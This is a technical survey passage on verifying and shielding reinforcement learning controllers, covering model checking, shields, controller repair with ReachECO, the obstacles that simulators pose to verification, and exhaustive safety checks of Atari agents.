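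On Crazy Climber, the simplified policy never collides, but the actual policy is certain to collide eventually. Verifying only the most likely actions can therefore give the wrong answer for a stochastic policy. The property being checked has no time limit, so a certain collision does not mean that collisions are frequent.

The table also shows that this approach saves space when the policy is deterministic, because such a policy visits only part of the environment, such as 625 of the 15,625 states in Avoidance. The random policies could reach as many states as the whole environment contains, so following them reduced only the number of moves between states, by 29 to 42 per cent. It also took much longer, and nearly all of that time went into building the model.

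The method needs a finite environment modeled explicitly as a Markov decision process. The study uses simplified models of the Atari games Freeway and Crazy Climber, so its results do not carry over to the original games. In the Freeway model, for instance, the chicken stays in the middle column and the screen has fewer pixels.

### Computing a shield as a game

Model checking can show that a policy is unsafe, but it does not provide a better action. A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect.

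Engineers can compute a classical shield from the same kind of finite model by treating safety as a game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any next state that the model allows. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. To find the states from which it can always win, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe.
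2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In every remaining state, at least one action keeps the system among the remaining states whatever the environment does. The shield stores these actions and allows only them. The removed states and the unsafe states are the losing states.

For example, suppose a car can either coast or brake by 4 m/s each second and, as before, its distance to the obstacle falls by its current speed. At 4 m and 4 m/s, it hits the obstacle in the next second whatever it does, so the first round removes this state. At 12 m and 8 m/s, braking leads to that state and coasting leads to a worse one, so the second round removes this state too. At 20 m and 8 m/s, coasting leads to the removed state at 12 m and 8 m/s, while braking leads to 12 m and 4 m/s, from which the car can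 still stop. The shield therefore allows only braking in this last state. If the network selects coasting there, the shield overrides it three seconds before the collision would have happened.

A shield of this kind guarantees safety for all time under any policy, so the network itself needs no verification. The guarantee requires a starting state from which the agent can win and a model that includes everything the real environment might do. If the model leaves out a wet road, for example, the shield may allow a car to coast where it should brake. A shield also does not guarantee that the agent performs its task well, since a car that brakes to a halt and stays there is still safe.

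The main obstacle is getting the finite model, which the classical construction requires in advance. Some researchers learn the model from data, while one shield for Atari agents instead uses the emulator to simulate a few steps ahead.

### Shielding only where verification failed

A classical shield checks every action, which can take far longer than running the network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses verification to find where the shield can be switched off.

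More than 250 agents were trained on each of two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot uses its own sensors to navigate an unknown area. The five best agents in Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs on which each of them acts unsafely. In later runs without a shield, collision rates were 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. At a rate of 0.4 per cent per trial, about two-thirds of 100-trial batches would contain no collisions, so the earlier result was weak evidence of safety.

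A full shield prevented all collisions in Particle World. It replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but made each decision 31 to 40 times slower, because it also had to check all the actions that were already safe. To avoid most of these checks, Corsi and colleagues prepare a map of the inputs before the agent is deployed:

1. The sampling tool ε-ProVe divides the inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not.
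2. The verifier Marabou tries to prove that each probably safe region really is safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm combines the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000 on average, into a smaller number of larger ones. Otherwise, looking up the current input would itself take too long.

During operation, the shield is active only when the input lies in an unsafe region. Clustering may place some safe inputs in these regions, which adds time but does not weaken the guarantee.

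| Task | Time with shield active | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent in Particle World, but it has to run only once. The remaining slowdown is large, partly because the shield contained 1,000 logical formulas. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step to save time. The best results in the table therefore come with only a probabilistic guarantee that the shield is active wherever it is needed.

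The proofs in the second step cover single decisions, so they guarantee only that the agent follows its rules, such as not turning towards a wall directly beside it. Someone who knows the dynamics has to write rules sufficient to prevent every collision.

### Repairing the controller itself

Another option is to change the controller so that it no longer needs a shield. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses a failed reachability analysis to find which actions to change. The name refers to engineering change orders, small corrections to an existing electronic circuit.

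Forbidding the last action before a violation is not always enough to prevent it. At 12 m and 8 m/s, the car collides whether it coasts or brakes, so the controller has to brake one step earlier, at 20 m. In a larger system, the last chance to prevent the harm may be many steps before it occurs.

ReachECO works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each cell. Kresse and colleagues used differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent, as a neural network does, but consist of small lookup tables that a circuit can store exactly. A verifier can simply read off the action for a cell and does not have to bound the output of a network. The repair works as follows:

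1. Compute the reachable boxes one step at a time, splitting them at the borders between cells.
2. If a box could enter an unsafe state, try other actions for it.
3. If none of them works, return to the box that it came from and look for a safe plan that is one step longer. Keep going back until a plan succeeds.
4. Combine the plans for all the failing boxes into one controller. Two plans may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for a choice that satisfies all of them and changes the controller as little as possible.
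5. Restart the reachability analysis from the first step that the changes affect.

The search in steps 2 and 3 solves the same game that produces a shield, but ReachECO solves it only around the failures. It also stores the losing states so that it does not explore them again. If the analysis reaches the end of the horizon without a failure, the repaired controller is safe for that long. If the reachable boxes stop spreading to new states, the controller is safe for all time.

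Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that its certificates are correct, but it may stop without finding a repair. If it tries every action and the constraint solver does not time out, it is guaranteed to find a repair whenever the reachability analysis can verify one. Trying every action is usually too slow, so in practice ReachECO tries only some.

### Cruise control, docking and a car

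The first test was adaptive cruise control (ACC), whose two state variables are the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. Before the repair, the five trained controllers collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, because collisions carry a large penalty. The repair took about 19 seconds when ReachECO was given only the rule that a collision is unsafe and full braking as the only alternative. Some plans had to begin at least 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds, before the violation. The benchmark is not a realistic model of driving, since the relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

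When ReachECO received the exact set of losing states in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed the output in about 8 per cent of states. A comparison method that retrained the same kind of controller on its failures also produced a proof, but took 25 seconds and changed the output in 97 per cent of states. Another method, which retrained an ordinary network with a reward for keeping its distance, never became fully safe even in simulation.

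Mandal and colleagues had certified Docking2D, a spacecraft docking problem, for starts up to 11 m away along each axis. In the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, no tool could verify it for the full starting region. ReachECO proved three controllers safe from starts 70 to 120 m away along each axis until they docked, which took more than 850 steps. The table shows how much ReachECO had to change to do this.

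| Controller | Safe simulated runs before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 hours |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 hours |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 hours |

The second controller passed without repair, so much of the progress on this problem comes from using a controller that is easy to analyse. Kresse and colleagues did not obtain a proof for the competition's neural network. The third controller did need repair. Almost a quarter of its runs were unsafe, but ReachECO made it provably safe by changing fewer than one cell in 100,000.

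In Car2D, a car must steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the analysis. Simulated runs almost never visit some of the changed cells, and Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether these cells contained rare but real failures or the analysis had raised a false alarm. The proof holds in either case, but the repair may have changed some actions that were already safe.

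None of the three systems has more than four state variables. In Docking2D, each variable has 161 thresholds, which gives about 690 million cells. The same resolution with twelve variables would give about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells it reaches, but Kresse and colleagues still consider larger systems the most important open challenge. They also had to derive bounds on the motion separately for each system from its equations, including the motion between controller decisions.

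## What a complex simulator does not give a verifier

Kresse and colleagues could derive bounds on the motion because they had the equations. Many reinforcement learning environments exist only as a program that runs them one step at a time. A well-studied example is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for training agents on Atari 2600 games. It runs each game on Stella, a program that emulates the console's hardware.

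### What each method needs

A model checker needs a complete description of the system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: the states, the actions, the possible transitions, the starting states, and labels that record which basic statements, such as "the agent is in room 2", are true in each state. Someone using an emulator knows the actions and can save a starting state, but sees transitions only one at a time and gets no labels.

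| Method | What it needs from the environment | What an emulator provides |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | equations that map a whole set of states to a set containing every next state | the next state for one state and one action |
| Certificates | bounds on the certificate's next value, or its rate of change, across whole regions | the next value at single states |
| Finite abstraction | known state variables, and every cell that the system can enter from each cell | a saved state as a block of unlabelled bytes |
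| Classical shield | every next state that the environment might produce for each action | the next state that occurred in this run |
| Any safety proof | a definition of the unsafe states | a screen image, a score and often a count of lives |

ALE uses very little of the game's state. According to Giacobbe and Kroening, it sends the agent's input to the emulator, then reads the screen and two fixed memory addresses, one for the score and one for the remaining lives.

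Saved states are still useful. An Atari agent has 18 possible actions, so calling the simulator 18 times from one saved state gives the exact result of every action in that state. These results give no information about a state where the ball is one pixel further left.

### Inside the Atari 2600

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes the console's three main chips in detail. A 6507 processor runs the game's program from the cartridge. Another chip contains 128 bytes of memory, a timer and the joystick inputs, and a video chip produces the picture and sound.

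The memory has 1,024 bits, so it has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ possible contents, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A game reaches only a tiny fraction of them, but finding out which ones is itself a reachability problem. The full state also includes the timer and the registers of the processor and video chip. Larger cartridges contain more program code than the processor can address, so the game switches between pages of 4 kilobytes. The same memory contents can then lead to different next states depending on the current page. Some cartridges also have extra memory.

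The picture is hard to express as a formula because the console does not store it. The program has to change the video chip's registers while the television draws each line, so an instruction that runs slightly late can move an object on the screen. Each frame lasts about 20,000 processor cycles, enough for thousands of instructions, many of which are branches that depend on earlier results.

The policy receives only this picture, which is 210 by 160 pixels. Researchers usually shrink it to 84 by 84 grey pixels and combine the last four frames. The network then has 28,224 inputs, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks.

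A verifier can easily bound the pixel values of one frame with a box, but boxes represent moving objects poorly. When a white ball moves across a black background, the pixels at its old position change from white to black and those at its new position from black to white. A box that contains both frames also contains images with two balls and with none. To exclude these, the verifier needs a description of how the program draws the ball.

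### Contacts, cameras and runs that differ

A physics engine such as MuJoCo avoids some of these problems. Its state is a documented list of positions, angles and velocities. Between contacts, these follow smooth equations of a kind that reachability tools can handle.

Contacts are harder for a verifier to handle. At each step, the engine determines which bodies touch and calculates forces that prevent them from passing through each other. If each contact point on a foot can be sticking, slipping or not touching, a foot with four points has 3⁴ = 81 combinations per step and about 10¹⁹ over ten steps, although most of these may never occur. The engine also finds the contact forces by repeated numerical approximation, so a verifier has to bound the result of that procedure instead of a simple formula.

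A driving simulator adds other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and a renderer, which computes the camera image. If the car turns slightly, the edges of most objects in view move across the image. The renderer also calculates shadows, reflections and which objects hide others. To analyse a range of car positions, a verifier would have to bound the effect of all these calculations on every pixel.

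A simulator may also give different results when run twice from the same state. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Some simulators also keep running while the policy computes its action, so the action takes effect later on a slower computer. One call to the simulator then returns only one of several possible next states, so a safe result does not rule out an unsafe one from the same state.

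### How hidden are the dynamics?

The source code of the Atari emulator Stella is public, and anyone with a copy of the cartridge can inspect the game's machine code. Giacobbe and Kroening describe the mechanics of Atari games as hidden inside the emulator, but the obstacle is mostly complexity. A verifier has to apply the program to huge sets of states, which is hard even when the code is readable.

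Maier and colleagues reimplemented the console's hardware in two programming languages, in roughly 9,000 and 10,000 lines. Both versions matched the memory and screen of a reference emulator in every tested frame of 64 games. The tests used only one fixed sequence of actions per game, so another sequence could reach code that the tests never ran. The researchers also proved a theorem about two modes of their own emulator, but it does not show that the emulator matches the original.

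The comparison revealed a fault in the reference emulator. One game uses uninitialised cartridge memory as a source of random numbers, and the emulator filled that memory according to the computer's clock, even when the user had fixed the random seed. The screen therefore differed from run to run, although the console's 128 bytes of memory stayed the same.

#### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution analyses a program for whole classes of inputs at once. It replaces unknown inputs with symbols, follows both sides of every branch that depends on them, and records the conditions for each path. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a short function that takes two inputs, a and b, and fails if two internal values, x and y, are equal. One path requires b = 0 and sets y = 4 and x = 2(a + b), so a solver finds the failure at a =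 2. Random tests would almost never find it, because a and b each have 2³² possible values.

For an Atari game, the symbols would stand for unknown bits of memory. If 20 branches per frame depend on them, there may be a million paths through one frame and a trillion through two. This path explosion also occurs with circuit designs, and *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) notes that it gets worse when the analysis covers several clock cycles. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists it among the core challenges. Engines usually limit how many times they follow a loop, so they could miss a failure that occurs just beyond that limit.

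Another remedy is to follow an actual run and use its values wherever the formulas become too difficult to solve. This can find failures, but it misses some paths and so cannot prove safety. Baldoni and colleagues consider exhaustive symbolic execution sound and complete in theory, but unlikely to work beyond small applications.

Even very old games can be too complex for a verifier to handle without changes. Lester (2020), in *Solving Interactive Fiction Games via Partial Evaluation and Bounded Model Checking*, used the tool CBMC to analyse text adventures from around 1980, in which players type commands such as "open door". CBMC translates all runs of a C program up to a fixed length into one logical formula. The program that ran the games had only 1,454 lines, but CBMC could not solve even simple games until Lester modified the program. Among other changes, Lester removed the code that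 displays text, limited the number of moves, and reduced each command from 2,048 unknown bits to 16. CBMC then solved a tutorial game and a shortened commercial one.

Solving a game means finding one winning sequence, which is easier than proving that no sequence of any length leads to an unsafe state. Simplifying the program can also introduce errors. One of Lester's early versions let the player pick up either of two items with the same name, while the original always chose the one with the lower number. Verifying the original through a simplified program therefore also requires proving that the simplification preserves the relevant behaviour.

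Atari games would be even harder. Lester chose text adventures partly because a player may need fewer than 100 commands to win, while an arcade game may need thousands of joystick inputs. The emulator adds another layer of code, and the policy adds a neural network whose inputs are formulas for thousands of pixels.

#### Reading objects from memory

Verification would be easier if the verifier could replace the 128 bytes with the positions and speeds of a few objects. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, found many of these positions in memory by tracking objects on the screen during play and looking for bytes that changed with them. They also altered individual bytes and observed the effect on the picture. Their memory-based method covered 44 games.

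They checked the method by comparing its results with objects detected by colour over 500 frames of play, counting two positions as matching if they were within 5 pixels of each other. This is accurate enough for training agents, but a 5-pixel error can make a collision look like a near miss. A safety proof would require the positions to be correct in every reachable state.

A verifier would also need a rule for how the objects move, which OCAtari does not provide. The visible objects may not determine the next state. For example, if a hidden counter controls when an enemy reappears, two states can have identical objects, but the enemy returns in the next frame in only one of them.

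#### Rewriting the game

Researchers can also replace the original program. For *JAXtari* (formerly JAXAtari), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games by hand. Each version has named state variables and a readable function that computes the next state. A verifier could analyse this function directly, although collisions and other game rules still create many branches.

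A proof about the rewritten game would not necessarily hold for the original. Delfosse and colleagues cannot guarantee that the two match exactly, and say that timing, collisions and rare cases may differ slightly. In their main comparison, they found that agents learn at similar rates and reach similar scores in 15 games. But they also warn that small differences prevent a trained policy from transferring directly between independent simulators, so a policy that is safe in one version may fail in the other.

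The rewritten games are much faster, and some of the simpler ones exceed 100 million steps per second when they don't draw the screen. At that speed, trying every value of five unknown bytes would take about three hours, and trying every value of eight would take 5,800 years.

Automatic translation has the same gap. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used coding agents to translate a Game Boy emulator and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot from MuJoCo. They define two versions of a game as equivalent if both give identical results for every random seed and sequence of actions. Because nobody can test every sequence, they compared 100 episodes. For HalfCheetah, they accepted differences of up to 0.001 per step.

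Comparing complete runs did not provide enough information to correct the HalfCheetah translation. After 42 attempts, it still contained errors, such as a force with the wrong sign. Separate tests of each component exposed these errors, and the agent then needed only five attempts. Karten and colleagues add that a better policy may reach states their tests never visited, so evidence gathered with one policy may not cover the next.

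### Why finitely many queries are not enough

Suppose a verifier knows nothing about the dynamics except the answers from a simulator. However many queries it makes, it cannot soundly prove safety for a continuous set of starting states:

1. Run the verifier on a simulator with safe dynamics F. It makes a finite number of queries and reports "safe".
2. Choose a starting state x* that it did not query. There must be one, because the starting set is infinite.
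3. Define new dynamics F′ that match F everywhere except at x*, where every action leads to an unsafe state.
4. Run the verifier on F′. It receives the same answers, makes the same queries and again reports "safe", which is now wrong.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help the verifier, because F and F′ give identical answers. Random queries do not help either, since a random draw from a continuous range will almost certainly miss x*.

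F′ can also be continuous, so the argument does not depend on a system behaving differently at a single isolated point, which real systems rarely do. For the braking car, suppose we test starting distances 1 cm apart. Between two of them, the next distance could drop by 35 m and rise again, so that a car starting there hits the obstacle while the cars on either side remain safe. The next distance would then have to change by 7,000 m per metre of starting distance. This is absurd for a real car, but we know that only from physics, not from the simulator's outputs.

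A simulator has finitely many states, but far too many to test. HalfCheetah's 18 position and velocity variables, at 64 bits each, allow up to 2¹¹⁵² combinations, more than the Atari's memory allows.

### What a limit on the rate of change is worth

A proven limit on how fast the outcome can change rules out such sudden drops. The car starts 40 to 44 m from the obstacle at 10 to 11 m/s. Suppose we know that its distance after five seconds changes by at most 5/16 m per metre of starting distance and at most 13/16 m per m/s of starting speed.

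A single run is then enough to show that the car doesn't hit the obstacle during the five seconds. Starting from the middle of the starting set, at 42 m and 10.5 m/s, the car is 4.59 m from the obstacle after five seconds. Every other start differs from this one by at most 2 m and 0.5 m/s, so its final distance differs by at most 0.625 + 0.406 = 1.03 m. The car is therefore at least 3.56 m away after five seconds from any start. Since it never reverses, it cannot have hit the obstacle earlier.

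A looser limit requires more runs. If we knew only that the final distance changes by at most 5 m for each 1 m of starting distance or 1 m/s of starting speed, ten runs on a five-by-two grid would be enough. Every start would be within 0.4 m and 0.25 m/s of a tested one, so its final distance could differ from that run's by at most 3.25 m. The tested run that ends closest to the obstacle starts at 40.4 m and 10.75 m/s, and after five seconds the car is 4.22 m away, which is more than 3.25 m.

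The number of runs needed to test a grid of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per axis, twelve variables need 10¹² runs. Karten and colleagues' version of HalfCheetah simulates 1.66 million steps per second, so 10¹² runs of 1,000 steps would take about 19 years.

Long runs also weaken the limit. If the difference between two states can grow by 20 per cent per step, it can reach about 9,100 times its original size in 50 steps. The test points then have to be much closer together, unless a certificate reduces the proof to single steps.

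Engineers can sometimes use masses, maximum speeds and motor strengths to derive a limit on how sharply a simulator's output changes with its input, but they cannot derive one from simulator runs alone. At some contacts, no finite limit exists. For example, a ball that just touches the edge of a table bounces, while one that passes slightly further out falls to the floor.

Nearby values in an Atari game's memory may have unrelated meanings. Delfosse and colleagues found that some games combine an object's type, direction and position in one byte, so adding 1 to it can turn one object into another. Derivatives can also be misleading. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but Maier and colleagues show that the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero because the cannon's position changes in whole-number jumps. Their emulator can replace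 this derivative with a smooth approximation, but the approximation does not bound the size of the real jumps.

### Three ways around the problem

The impossibility argument holds only if there are more cases than the verifier can test, nothing connects the untested cases to the tested ones, and the verdict has to cover every case. Removing any one of these conditions makes a guarantee possible.

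If there are few starting states and the system is deterministic, the verifier can run every case. Each start produces only one trace, so the verifier does not have to check all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible memory contents. Giacobbe and Kroening used this approach for Atari agents. It requires much more computation when the environment is random, because three possible outcomes per step produce 59,049 traces over ten steps and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over 100.

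A learned model of the simulator can predict untested cases from tested ones. As with the learned quadrotor dynamics, a proof about the model applies to the simulator only if the difference between the two is bounded, and engineers have to enlarge the reachable set by that bound at every step. Comparing the two at finitely many states cannot establish the bound, because they may disagree at other states. Engineers also need additional knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the outputs can change between states, or they have to accept a probabilistic guarantee.

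A probabilistic guarantee does not have to cover every case. If a policy failed from at least 1 per cent of random starts, the chance of 300 independent safe runs would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. After 300 safe runs, an engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation requires no knowledge of the dynamics. However, the guarantee applies only to starts drawn in the same way as the tests, and the policy could still fail in almost one run out of 100.

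## Checking Atari agents by exhaustive execution through the emulator

In 2021, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues checked trained Atari agents by running each agent from every start on a fixed list and inspecting every state it reached. They needed only the trained networks and the emulator in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE).

### Deciding which states are unsafe

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties by hand, for 31 games according to their paper's introduction but 30 according to its section on the properties. Each property has a labelling function that marks every state as safe or unsafe. The team tried to define these functions on the console's memory, but the bytes were hard to interpret even for simple properties, so the functions use the agent's past actions, the screen images, the score and the number of lives.

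The life count gives the simplest labels. For the property "the agent does not die", a state is unsafe if the agent has fewer lives than in the previous state.

Other labels come from the score. In Boxing, the agent loses a point for every hit it takes, and 100 hits are a knockout. The labelling function adds up the lost points and marks the state as unsafe when the total reaches −100.

Some events can be detected only from the screen image. In Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often in a short time. The life count also drops when an enemy kills the player, so overheating has to be identified from the heat bar in the lower right corner of the screen. Labels of this kind took the most work, and Giacobbe and colleagues consider them the most prone to mistakes. If a labelling function misses an overheated gun, the check will report an unsafe trace as safe.

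The paper singles out two groups of properties that agents ought to satisfy:

- A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier, or about a sixth of a second. Overheating is shallow because the agent only has to stop firing. So is stepping off the court in the basketball game Double Dunk.
- A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach 10 per cent of a human's score. In Bowling, for example, the ball must not miss all the pins. This property is not shallow, because the ball misses hundreds of frames after the throw.

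In the shorter conference version, Giacobbe and colleagues define a "minimal" property differently, as one that random play satisfies more than half the time. Most of the properties belong to neither group. One requires a strike on every throw in Bowling, which takes near-perfect play and has little to do with danger. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties highly subjective, so the overall pass rate is less informative than the results for individual properties.

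### Thirty starts, thirty traces

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that an Atari game without added randomness is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same state. An agent that always picks its highest-scoring action is deterministic too, so each start leads to exactly one trace.

To add variety, researchers often make the agent wait for a random number of frames before it takes control. ALE sends the "no operation" command during the wait, and the game keeps running. Some games also use the timing of the player's first input to set their random number generator, so a delay of one frame can change the rest of the game.

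Giacobbe and colleagues turned these idle starts into a complete list of cases:

1. Start the game and send "no operation" for k frames.
2. Let the agent play until the episode ends, and label every state on the way.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 29.
4. If none of the 30 traces contains an unsafe state, the agent satisfies the property.

They limited episodes to five minutes so that they could run more of them. At 60 frames per second, 30 traces contain at most 540,000 frames, which take little computation to run. The 28,224 pixel inputs make bound propagation difficult, but they are not a problem here because the check only has to run the network.

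The check also gives an exact failure rate, which random testing could only estimate. If three of the 30 traces are unsafe and all delays are equally likely, the agent fails with a probability of 10 per cent.

### What the agents did

Giacobbe and colleagues ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each was among the top five. They selected the best ones for which trained agents were available (A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow) and added the older DQN for comparison. They tested more than one implementation of some algorithms, making seven agents in total.

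Checking seven agents against 43 properties gave 301 analyses. In 72 of them (24 per cent), the agent satisfied the property on all 30 traces. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Three of those four were minimal. IQN had the most safe traces, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50 per cent. These figures do not fit a remark in the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time.

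The failures did not match what people find difficult. Some agents never died in games that are hard for people, yet every agent let the gun overheat in Assault.

In most analyses, either all 30 traces were safe or all 30 were unsafe, so the typical failure was not a rare accident. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that the properties are insensitive to random variation in the game. The traces may also agree because the starts, delayed by at most half a second, are too similar to test the agents much.

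Safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69, so differences in reward account for about half of the variation in safety (r² = 0.48). Agents with high reward tend to be safer, but they still need to be checked for safety.

The conference version covers 42 properties and six agents, omitting Ape-X. Again, 24 properties failed for every agent and four held for every agent. Giacobbe and colleagues report on their conference poster that no property outside the minimal group held for more than four of the six agents. The algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, so these failure rates describe agents of that period.

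### What "exact" covers

The longer version of the paper calls the method "exact", while the conference version calls it "explicit-state", meaning that it examines individual states one at a time. "Exact" is a fair description of the result for the 30 traces, because the method approximates nothing and raises no false alarms if the labels are correct.

The result does not cover any other start. It excludes a delay of 30 frames, although the paper describes ALE's usual range as 0 to 30. The poster also gives 0 to 30, which would make 31 starts. The result also covers only the first five minutes of play, so an agent that would make its first mistake in the sixth minute passes.

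The console's memory at power-on also varies, because the emulator fills it with values that depend on the computer's clock. A verifier has to fix these values to make a run repeatable, and the verdict then applies only to runs that start from them.

The agent also has to be deterministic. A3C learns a probability for each action, and its users often have it sample actions from these probabilities. The paper treats every agent as deterministic, so its results do not cover agents that sample their actions.

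ALE users can add randomness in several ways, and only some of them leave a list short enough to run in full.

| Source of randomness | What varies | Traces to run |
|---|---|---|
| Idle start | the delay before the agent takes control | 30 |
| Human start | which recorded opening by a human player comes first | one per opening |
| Random frame skip | whether each action lasts 3, 4 or 5 frames | up to 3ⁿ for n decisions |
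| Sticky actions | whether the game repeats the previous action, usually with a 25 per cent chance per frame | up to 2ⁿ for n frames |

With random frame skips, 20 decisions give 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) traces but cover only about 1.3 seconds of play. A simulator 100 times faster would not help much, because four more decisions multiply the number of traces by 81.

Sticky actions, the method ALE adopted, can repeat an action any number of times. Ten repeats in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but they are possible, so a proof has to include them. Over the same 1.3 seconds, or 80 frames, there are up to 2⁸⁰ traces, about 10²⁴.

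Some of these traces may reach the same state, and the verifier could then explore that state just once. But both the screen and the hidden timers have to match.

Agents can depend heavily on the absence of this randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares DQN with the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the game's determinism. In the game Asterix, sticky actions reduced the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123. If an agent like the Brute passed the check on 30 fixed traces, the verdict would be correct, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the agent behaves with sticky actions. DQN kept most of its average score, but sticky actions could still lead it to new safety violations.

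### A shield that looks ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues also used the emulator to prevent violations. A classical shield needs a finite model of the whole environment, which Atari games do not provide. Their bounded-prescience shield instead saves the current state of the game and tries out the next few steps, much as a simple chess program does. With a bound of H steps, it works as follows:

1. Save the emulator's state.
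2. Simulate H steps with the agent's own choices. If all the states are safe, go back to the saved state and take the agent's preferred action.
3. If a state is unsafe, return to an earlier one and try other actions.
4. Choose the action that the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe path of H steps.
5. If no action begins a safe path, take the agent's original choice.

This requires a ranking of all the actions, which these agents provide because their networks give every action a score or a probability.

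The paper's formal definition allows an action if at least one continuation is safe. Its introduction describes a stricter rule, under which every continuation has to be safe. That rule would forbid far too many actions. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken next to a busy lane can almost always walk into a car within five steps, whatever it does first.

The weaker rule works because the game is deterministic, so the shield can itself follow any safe path it finds. With sticky actions, the game may repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The shield would then have to check that a safe continuation exists after every possible outcome.

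#### Why the bound matters

Each second, the car from the discussion of classical shields can either coast or slow by 4 m/s, and its distance to the obstacle falls by its current speed. Suppose the car is 20 m from the obstacle, moving at 8 m/s, and the network ranks coasting highest. With a bound of two steps, the shield finds a path on which the car coasts to 12 m from the obstacle in the first step and reaches 4 m in the second. The shield allows coasting because this path has no collision.

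One second later, the car is at 12 m, moving at 8 m/s. Whether it coasts or brakes, it will hit the obstacle within two more seconds. The shield finds no safe path and gives control back to the network.

With a bound of three steps, the shield would have found at 20 m that every path beginning with coasting ends in a collision, and would have made the car brake. A classical shield avoids this problem because it computes all the losing states in advance. Bounded prescience only guarantees that the agent picks an action with a safe path of H steps whenever one exists.

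#### The cost of looking further

With n actions per step, there are up to nᴴ paths of H steps. With all 18 Atari actions, five steps give 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, paths, and ten steps give about 3.6 trillion. Many games use only some of the actions, which greatly reduces the number of paths. If only "up", "down" and "stay" matter, five steps give 243 paths.

The shield rarely has to try every path. As long as the agent's own choices are safe, the shield simulates only one. It also stores unsafe paths between decisions, and stops searching as soon as it finds a safe path for the best available action. The search is slowest when no safe path exists, because the shield has to try them all to establish that.

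Paths that begin the same way share their first steps, so a full search over five steps takes about 2 million emulator steps. The fastest version of ALE that Delfosse and colleagues measured runs up to 360,000 steps per second, with many games in parallel. At that speed, one decision could take more than five seconds, but an agent that acts every four frames makes 15 decisions per second. Their rewritten games run at least 1 million steps per second, which would reduce the time to about two seconds. But a shield that looks ahead in a rewritten game can protect only an agent that also plays in that game, because the original may respond differently.

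### What the shield fixed

With a bound of five steps, the shield made both DQN and IQN satisfy all the shallow properties on the 30 traces, without further training. According to the paper's introduction, three steps are enough. If each action lasts four frames, three steps cover 12 frames, slightly more than the 10 frames in the definition of a shallow property.

The shield also fixed some harder properties, mostly those that the agent had already satisfied on nearly every trace. But DQN had no safe traces for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and IQN had none for 21.

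The conference version reports similar results for all six agents. With the shield, the number of properties that every agent satisfied rose from four to nine, but the number that every agent violated fell only from 24 to 22. The shield therefore works well against mistakes that the agent can correct at the last moment but does little about most others.

The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why training did not prevent the violations, since an agent that learns from reward gains little by avoiding them.

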